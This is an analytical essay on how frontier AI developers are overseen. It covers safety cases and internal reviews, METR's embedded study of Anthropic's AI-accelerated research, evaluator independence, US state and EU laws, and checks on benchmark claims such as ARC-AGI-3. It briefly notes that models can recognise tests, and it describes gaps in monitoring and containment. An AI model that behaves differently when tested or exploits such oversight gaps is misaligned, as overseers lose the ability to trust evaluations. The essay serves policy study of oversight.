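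The approvers could reject a case because of a failed test, an escape, or a monitor that missed too much, but an omission is much harder to find. Developers who follow the guidelines must account for the remaining risks, and Mowshowitz worries about an approach that lists dangers and answers them one by one. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI could have written a safety case for its long-horizon model that cited all the existing evaluations and made only true statements, yet contained no sub-claim about very long sessions. To catch such a gap, a reviewer needs the authority to add a sub-claim and demand evidence for it, much as NRC inspectors at Vogtle could pursue faults not on the ITAAC list.

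OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the checks to the steps that the September guidelines left out. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, the argument that it is safe has to rely more on its alignment.

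A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, but that wording does not specify which cases must go to the group. Outside assessors will examine some of the same evidence under agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November, and METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run to date. METR's findings would act as a gate on training only if OpenAI waited for them before continuing the run.

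## METR's review of Anthropic: outside assessors and their access

METR published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic shortly before signing its agreement with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

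On 15 October, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. The study began well before that agreement and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study's terms gave METR much weaker rights to publish than the agreement does.

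### What METR could see and publish

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any increase came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its methods, records of how much code its teams produced, staff surveys, and internal documents on research AI did by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

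Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes that these two researchers know more about measuring this kind of acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help must have made the study much better informed, but it also made METR reliant on Anthropic for part of the analysis as well as the data.

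METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's findings did depend on the removed material. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

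McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing the causes of a dangerous acceleration could spread it. But both reasons apply to much of the same material, and only Anthropic and METR can tell how much of it Anthropic would have released if it had no commercial interest. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

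Anthropic did not pay for the study. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no compensation for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

Unlike the NRC at Vogtle, METR had no power to stop training or a release. It could only examine the unpublished data and write about it, and its account had gaps.

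### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was created by the research organisation Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a more concrete version of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

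METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. Most staff on the project came to believe that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some team members still disagreed. METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. This makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the team's conclusion.

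The estimate relies on recent models that the public cannot use. METR's data included three models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. The new models make that much harder to argue. They also show how sensitive the figure is to a few data points, since Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

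METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but with great uncertainty. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, reporting on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain can't be taken as the company's. The two figures can both be right. If AI speeds up 60% of a project twelvefold and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/12, or 45%, of its original time, making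 it only about 2.2 times as fast.

The amount of code produced is a similarly indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, more productive researchers can still be short of computing power for their experiments.

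METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates rose again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

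### How near Anthropic's threshold

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the threshold for automated research as not yet reached. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more. Six weeks later, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

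A model can cross the threshold either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or by doubling the pace of progress. METR's findings do not suggest that Anthropic has a model that could do the first. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The dispute is about the second route.

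For that route, METR measured nearly the right thing. It compared actual rates of progress, as the policy has required since version 3.4, and did not estimate how slow research would have been without AI. It also covered about a year, which suits a criterion of two years' progress in one year. The September card could not have covered that whole year, and Model 4 finished training only in September or October, so the card and METR's report can differ without dishonesty on either side.

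The match is still imperfect because the policy concerns AI progress in general, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks and was less sure about broader ones. A yearly average can also understate the current pace. If the rate had climbed steadily from its old level to 2.8 times that level, the average would be 1.9. METR's judgement that the October pace was about double suggests a smaller increase, but does not rule out one this large.

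The measured figure is 5% short of doubling, a gap much smaller than the width of the interval. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. The measurement therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though METR's broader judgement puts the company almost exactly on it.

The answer also depends on how much of the increase must come from AI. The policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and a share of 80% easily meets that requirement. A stricter test would require AI alone to double the pace. If the current pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times its old level, which would fail this test. Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable under the text of the policy, but not certain.

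The estimate is so close to the threshold that the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The rule that applied to Claude Opus 4 resolved doubt in favour of more safeguards, so a pace of about 1.9 would clearly count as crossing the threshold under that rule.

McCandlish replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report in the coming weeks on the company's own analysis, including where it stood under the policy. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he has a leading role in deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

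Crossing the threshold would not automatically force a delay, because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay also depend on evidence about its competitors. It would more certainly require outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The second objection now seems right. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

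### Independence from the developer

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal data, so a company can respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next request. Anthropic does not appear to have punished METR for its criticism in May, since it gave METR much deeper access afterwards. But other evaluators cannot count on the same treatment, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its findings without anyone asking it to.

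Control over publication limits assessors more directly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps, but if a company can block a report, readers cannot tell which findings it would have blocked.

Under the October agreement, Anthropic gave up much of that control. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but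 METR may criticise them publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms are much better than those of the acceleration study. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

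Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is hard to reconcile with the spirit of this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one who has other significant business with a developer should be allowed to work inside the company as its embedded evaluator.

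METR avoids that conflict but still has ties to the companies it assesses. It uses their tokens and, as its *Featured Research* acknowledges, has advised developers on their safety policies. People who helped design a type of rule may find it harder to notice what the rule leaves out. Refusing payment also makes an evaluator depend on donors, which could limit how many companies it can study at once.

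Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can have too little time to reach a reliable conclusion. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and drew no firm conclusion. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and repeatedly changed its mind about bottlenecks, which suggests that a three- or four-week study could easily have reached a different answer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside assessors need more than extra time with a finished model. It notes that harm can occur before release and that models can recognise tests. Apollo also points to the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert, which assessors cannot learn about by prompting the model.

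An evaluator inside the company can examine records of real use, which helps show where a system behaves differently in practice than in tests. But the evaluator still sees only what the company recorded, and rare behaviour may not have occurred yet.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let assessors interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a procedure, borrowed partly from auditing in other high-stakes industries, in which the developer states a specific safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. Apollo warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

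Apollo's procedure would have helped with Anthropic's threshold. If the company had asked METR to test the claim that progress had not doubled, the two would have had to agree in advance on the index, the baseline and how to treat an estimate of 1.9. Instead, METR published a measurement, one of its staff gave her own reading of the policy, and Anthropic promised to answer later. Under Apollo's procedure, however, a developer can choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators would need the right to propose claims too.

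### OpenAI's September pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

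OpenAI now gives outside assessors much deeper access than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Depending on the assignment, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different points in training, and can talk to the engineers responsible. But OpenAI gives each organisation what it needs for a particular question, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors.

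| | METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | METR's team at Anthropic from October | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal data on research and unreleased models | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records of interventions |
| Main limits | Sensitive topics; some data withheld | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
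| Publication | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits of its work |

The limits on conversation are the clearest departure from the pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is likely to discourage an employee with bad news about the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, adds that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Staff conversations are important because an assessor can learn from them which questions it has failed to ask.

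Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as support for its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention the September pledge. His conclusion seems right, because OpenAI has given outsiders serious access for particular investigations but has not matched the access Anthropic gave METR.

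OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list, and they have a way to get an official statement about things they learn informally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo could therefore tell readers if OpenAI refused too many of its requests, although it could not make OpenAI grant them.

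## Who may write the criteria and stop a release: laws and proposals

METR and Apollo Research examine Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement with those companies, and neither can stop a release. Only a law could give an outsider that power, and most of the new laws on frontier models don't. A government can make a developer publish its criteria, have an auditor check that the developer follows them, test the model, or block its release. These powers all involve safety evidence, but a government can have any one of them without the others. For example, a developer can publish a weak criterion, follow it and pass every audit without anyone outside the company ever testing the model.

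### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must write, publish and follow a framework describing their capability thresholds, how they test for them, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. By the time of release, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

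The law leaves the thresholds and pass criteria to the developer. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had considered stronger terms. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that required annual outside audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

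New York at first went much further. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could seek a court order against a violation, as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

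According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor negotiated a replacement with lawmakers before signing this version on 19 December 2025, then signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. This version was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so New York may have had a legal standard for blocking releases for about a week in March.

The replacement, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It contains one gate, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses,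 owners and contacts. The regulator may ask for more information, but the filing does not depend on how safe the model is.

Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the law largely copies the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, that the annual audits start a year later, and that the maximum fines match New York's. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must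 publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. The law expressly does not require an assessment before a developer builds or releases a model.

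An earlier version of the law would have had private organisations certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

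AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling their services in California from that date (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois will need auditors a year before that deadline, and two years before the date California's legislators once thought realistic.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test models and restrict their release. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

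Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

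These powers still differ from the NRC's at Vogtle, where the plant had to wait for the regulator's approval before loading fuel. A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval and keep it on sale while the Commission decides whether to act.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to proceed only if the model meets them. They normally have to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

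| Law | Published criteria | Compliance audit | Government test | Power to block | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No | No | Only for a missing disclosure statement or payment | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No | No | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
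| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Rules for auditors only | No | No | Deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | None for developers |
| EU AI Act and code | Mainly to the AI Office | Commission can demand documents | Yes | Yes, by order | Enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### A model that misses its developer's own criterion

Suppose a large developer's published framework commits it to release a model only if expert attackers get dangerous biological advice in at most 1% of their attempts. Two weeks before the planned launch, the attackers succeed in 4% of attempts. The developer can repair the safeguards and test again, postpone the launch, release the model anyway, or raise the limit to 5% and then release the model.

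California's law lets a developer repair a model or delay its release without telling the public. The developer has to publish test results only when it releases the model, and a failed test isn't one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days. The developer's staff may keep using the model unless the framework forbids it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot obtain the summary.

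If the developer releases the model without changing the framework, it breaks the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. It must also publish a summary of the test results. It may redact the summary to protect trade secrets or security if it explains why. If it hides the failure, the Attorney General may learn of it from an employee, since the law protects safety staff who report violations.

Raising the limit to 5% at this point would be an override. SB 53 allows this and gives the developer 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The developer could apparently change the limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new limit a month later. A court might rule that the developer had to comply with the version on its website, but the law does not clearly require the developer to publish the new limit before releasing the model.

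The framework's wording matters even more. If the developer promised there only to "consider" the attackers' success rate, it could release the model whether the rate was 4% or 40% without breaking that promise. SB 53 therefore makes a precise criterion riskier for the developer than a vague one, which gives companies that want to avoid fines a reason to replace numbers with general descriptions of their process.

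New York's amended law would give a similar result from January 2027, with higher fines for repeated violations. Under the original RAISE Act, the Attorney General could have gone to court to stop the release. The missed criterion would have been useful evidence that the risk was unreasonable, and the developer could not have settled that question by conveniently changing the criterion from 1% to 5%.

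From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could discover that a developer had released a model in breach of its framework. But the audit is annual, so the auditor might discover this many months after the release. If the developer had changed the limit before the release, an auditor who checked only compliance with the framework might find nothing wrong. SB 813 and AB 1405 would add no duty in this case.

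In Europe, a developer that has signed the code would break its commitment by releasing the model at 4% under the old criterion. If it raised the limit to 5%, it would have to give the AI Office the new framework and explain the change. The Commission would not have to accept the new limit, because the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on the developer's own criterion. It could evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict it, but the developer could start selling the model while the Commission was deciding.

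The fines differ just as much. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The fine is therefore unlikely to affect a launch, though the bad publicity might. A fine of 3% of the same company's annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require published criteria, audits and government tests, but would not let the government block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints it with a commentary. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments"; the developer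 would make that decision and disclose CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that these tests would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI finished 80% of its tests on time and each test found 80% of serious faults, it would find 64% of the faults before release. If developers acted on three-quarters of those findings, the tests would prevent 48% of the faults. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it is late, instead of automatically permitting release. This would delay developers somewhat, but would remove any advantage in submitting a model when the agency was overloaded.

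The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules immediately while CAISI still needed years to develop its tests. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator thezvi considers the blueprint a serious starting point but shares the concern about state laws. He thinks million-dollar fines are far too small and worries that the federal government might enforce the rules selectively or not at all.

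Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI did, modelling it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. According to Khan, the framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone because competitors might not follow. The framework fits that argument because a government gate would bind all of them. But a gate at deployment would not check how developers use models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made further legislative proposals in November.

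In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation that can fine or expel brokers. It has power over them because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government commission supervises it. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer that failed a test could leave.

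Rubio-Licht also reports that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to set measurement standards, report failed tests to the people who need to know, and make companies fix the faults.

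The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not create such a duty. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

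OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the Accord, but the Accord doesn't fully explain them, because Altman had pledged to embed evaluators before it.

### Who should write the criteria

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. Developers know the most about their own models. In response, California lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check.

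Developers can also revise their criteria quickly, as Anthropic has often done. But a federal agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons before it can change a binding rule. By the time it finishes, the models may be too capable for the test to be useful, as Anthropic's already are for most of the quick biology tests.

But a developer can just as quickly weaken a criterion that is about to delay a product. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would write the framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. An audit of compliance with the framework would not show whether the report was complete. Khan proposes that the company file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

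Competition makes the conflict of interest worse because a developer that sets its limit at 1% may have to delay a model that a competitor with a 5% limit could release. A public criterion that applies to every developer removes this disadvantage and is also fairer to the people at risk, who have no say in a company's policy.

California has so far trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. SB 53 does not let the state test a model or require a developer to accept an audit, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs more capacity to evaluate and assess. Expertise is also scarce. Since working on their report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author has moved to the California office that receives developers' safety reports. Such moves spread knowledge but make it harder to find experts with no ties to the companies.

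It would be better for one group to set the acceptable level of risk and another to design the tests that measure it. How much danger the public should accept is a political question, and a company's technical knowledge does not entitle it to answer alone. Developers and outside evaluators are better placed to design the tests. At Vogtle, most of the criteria came from Westinghouse's standard design, but any change needed the NRC's approval. An AI regulator could likewise let developers draft the criteria and require its approval for any change after testing had begun.

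Developers would still have influence under this arrangement. Khan notes that whoever defines the measure of a danger largely decides what counts as dangerous. If a law strictly limited automated AI research but used a benchmark written by the companies, they could make the limit easy to meet. The regulator would therefore need enough expertise to reject a test as well as interpret its result.

### The fear of a licensing regime

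A government that can refuse permission can misuse that power. Officials could hold up a company they disliked, favour one with better political connections, or delay a useful model because they would be blamed if something went wrong. Khan describes OpenAI's wish to avoid a single government censor as a legitimate value. Small developers might also suffer, because established developers could afford tests and audits more easily than a new company trying to enter the frontier market.

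Even tests that cannot formally block a release may become a licensing requirement. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, approved of OpenAI's plan because a civilian agency would do the testing, mostly without classified methods. He worried that the president's executive order of early June, which set up a voluntary but classified process, could lead to a permit that was compulsory in practice. Thezvi expects that the national security agencies would get involved if a result were alarming enough, whether or not the law gave them a role, and that the main developers would comply.

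If this is right, a government without the legal power to block a model may still block it informally, without a published criterion, a deadline or a right of appeal. A law granting this power could require all three, and would then protect developers better than an unwritten power would. It would also cover cases such as biological attacks, where disclosure and lawsuits are least useful because they cannot undo the harm.

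Public testing is more practical when there are few companies to test. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that the government could assess them directly instead of building an industry of private auditors. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks computing power would be a smaller problem than the cost of hiring experts whom the same companies also want to hire.

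Evaluators can rarely write criteria for AI as exact as the cable distances required at the Vogtle nuclear plant. The less exact the criteria, the more a licence depends on an official's discretion, which is what opponents of licensing fear. When a developer judges its own model, inexact criteria leave that discretion to executives, who have a financial interest in the result.

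## Checking claims of capability: ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and OpenAI's proofs

Developers can announce a benchmark score or a mathematical proof without anyone's permission. The laws on frontier models deal mainly with dangerous abilities and safeguards, so nonprofit organisations, academics and journalists do most of the checking of claims of capability. Their work is easier than a safety evaluator's in one respect, because a puzzle or a proof has a much more exact criterion for success than a safeguard against biological weapons. But the test may contain errors, and people can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct score.

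### ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, then complete a series of levels. Humans can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Models are scored on their efficiency against that baseline, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted moves gets less credit.

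Anyone can practise on the public games. ARC Prize keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. It has to send these games to the developers' servers, so it requires the developers to agree not to retain any data. It admits that some leakage is still possible. A third set, used for ARC Prize's competition, is open only to a few trusted parties.

To verify a score, ARC Prize first records the model's name, reasoning level and token limits in a public configuration file. It then runs the model once on the semi-private games using open-source software, with web search and code execution off unless the file states otherwise. It publishes the score and replays of the model's moves no later than 30 days after the model's public release. For open-source systems submitted by outsiders, it also checks that the public and semi-private scores are within 15 percentage points, since a large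 gap could mean that the system has learned the public games. ARC Prize lets only developers with a verified score display its badge. It can withhold the badge and a place on the leaderboard, but it cannot stop a company from advertising its own score.

The foundation accepts money from AI laboratories and discloses it. Staff with a stake in a laboratory take no part in decisions about testing that laboratory. Three academics review the foundation's methods, but not each result.

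OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two sets of verified scores on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort. Each run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, and at every level the run with the Provider Adapter was cheaper.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
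| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

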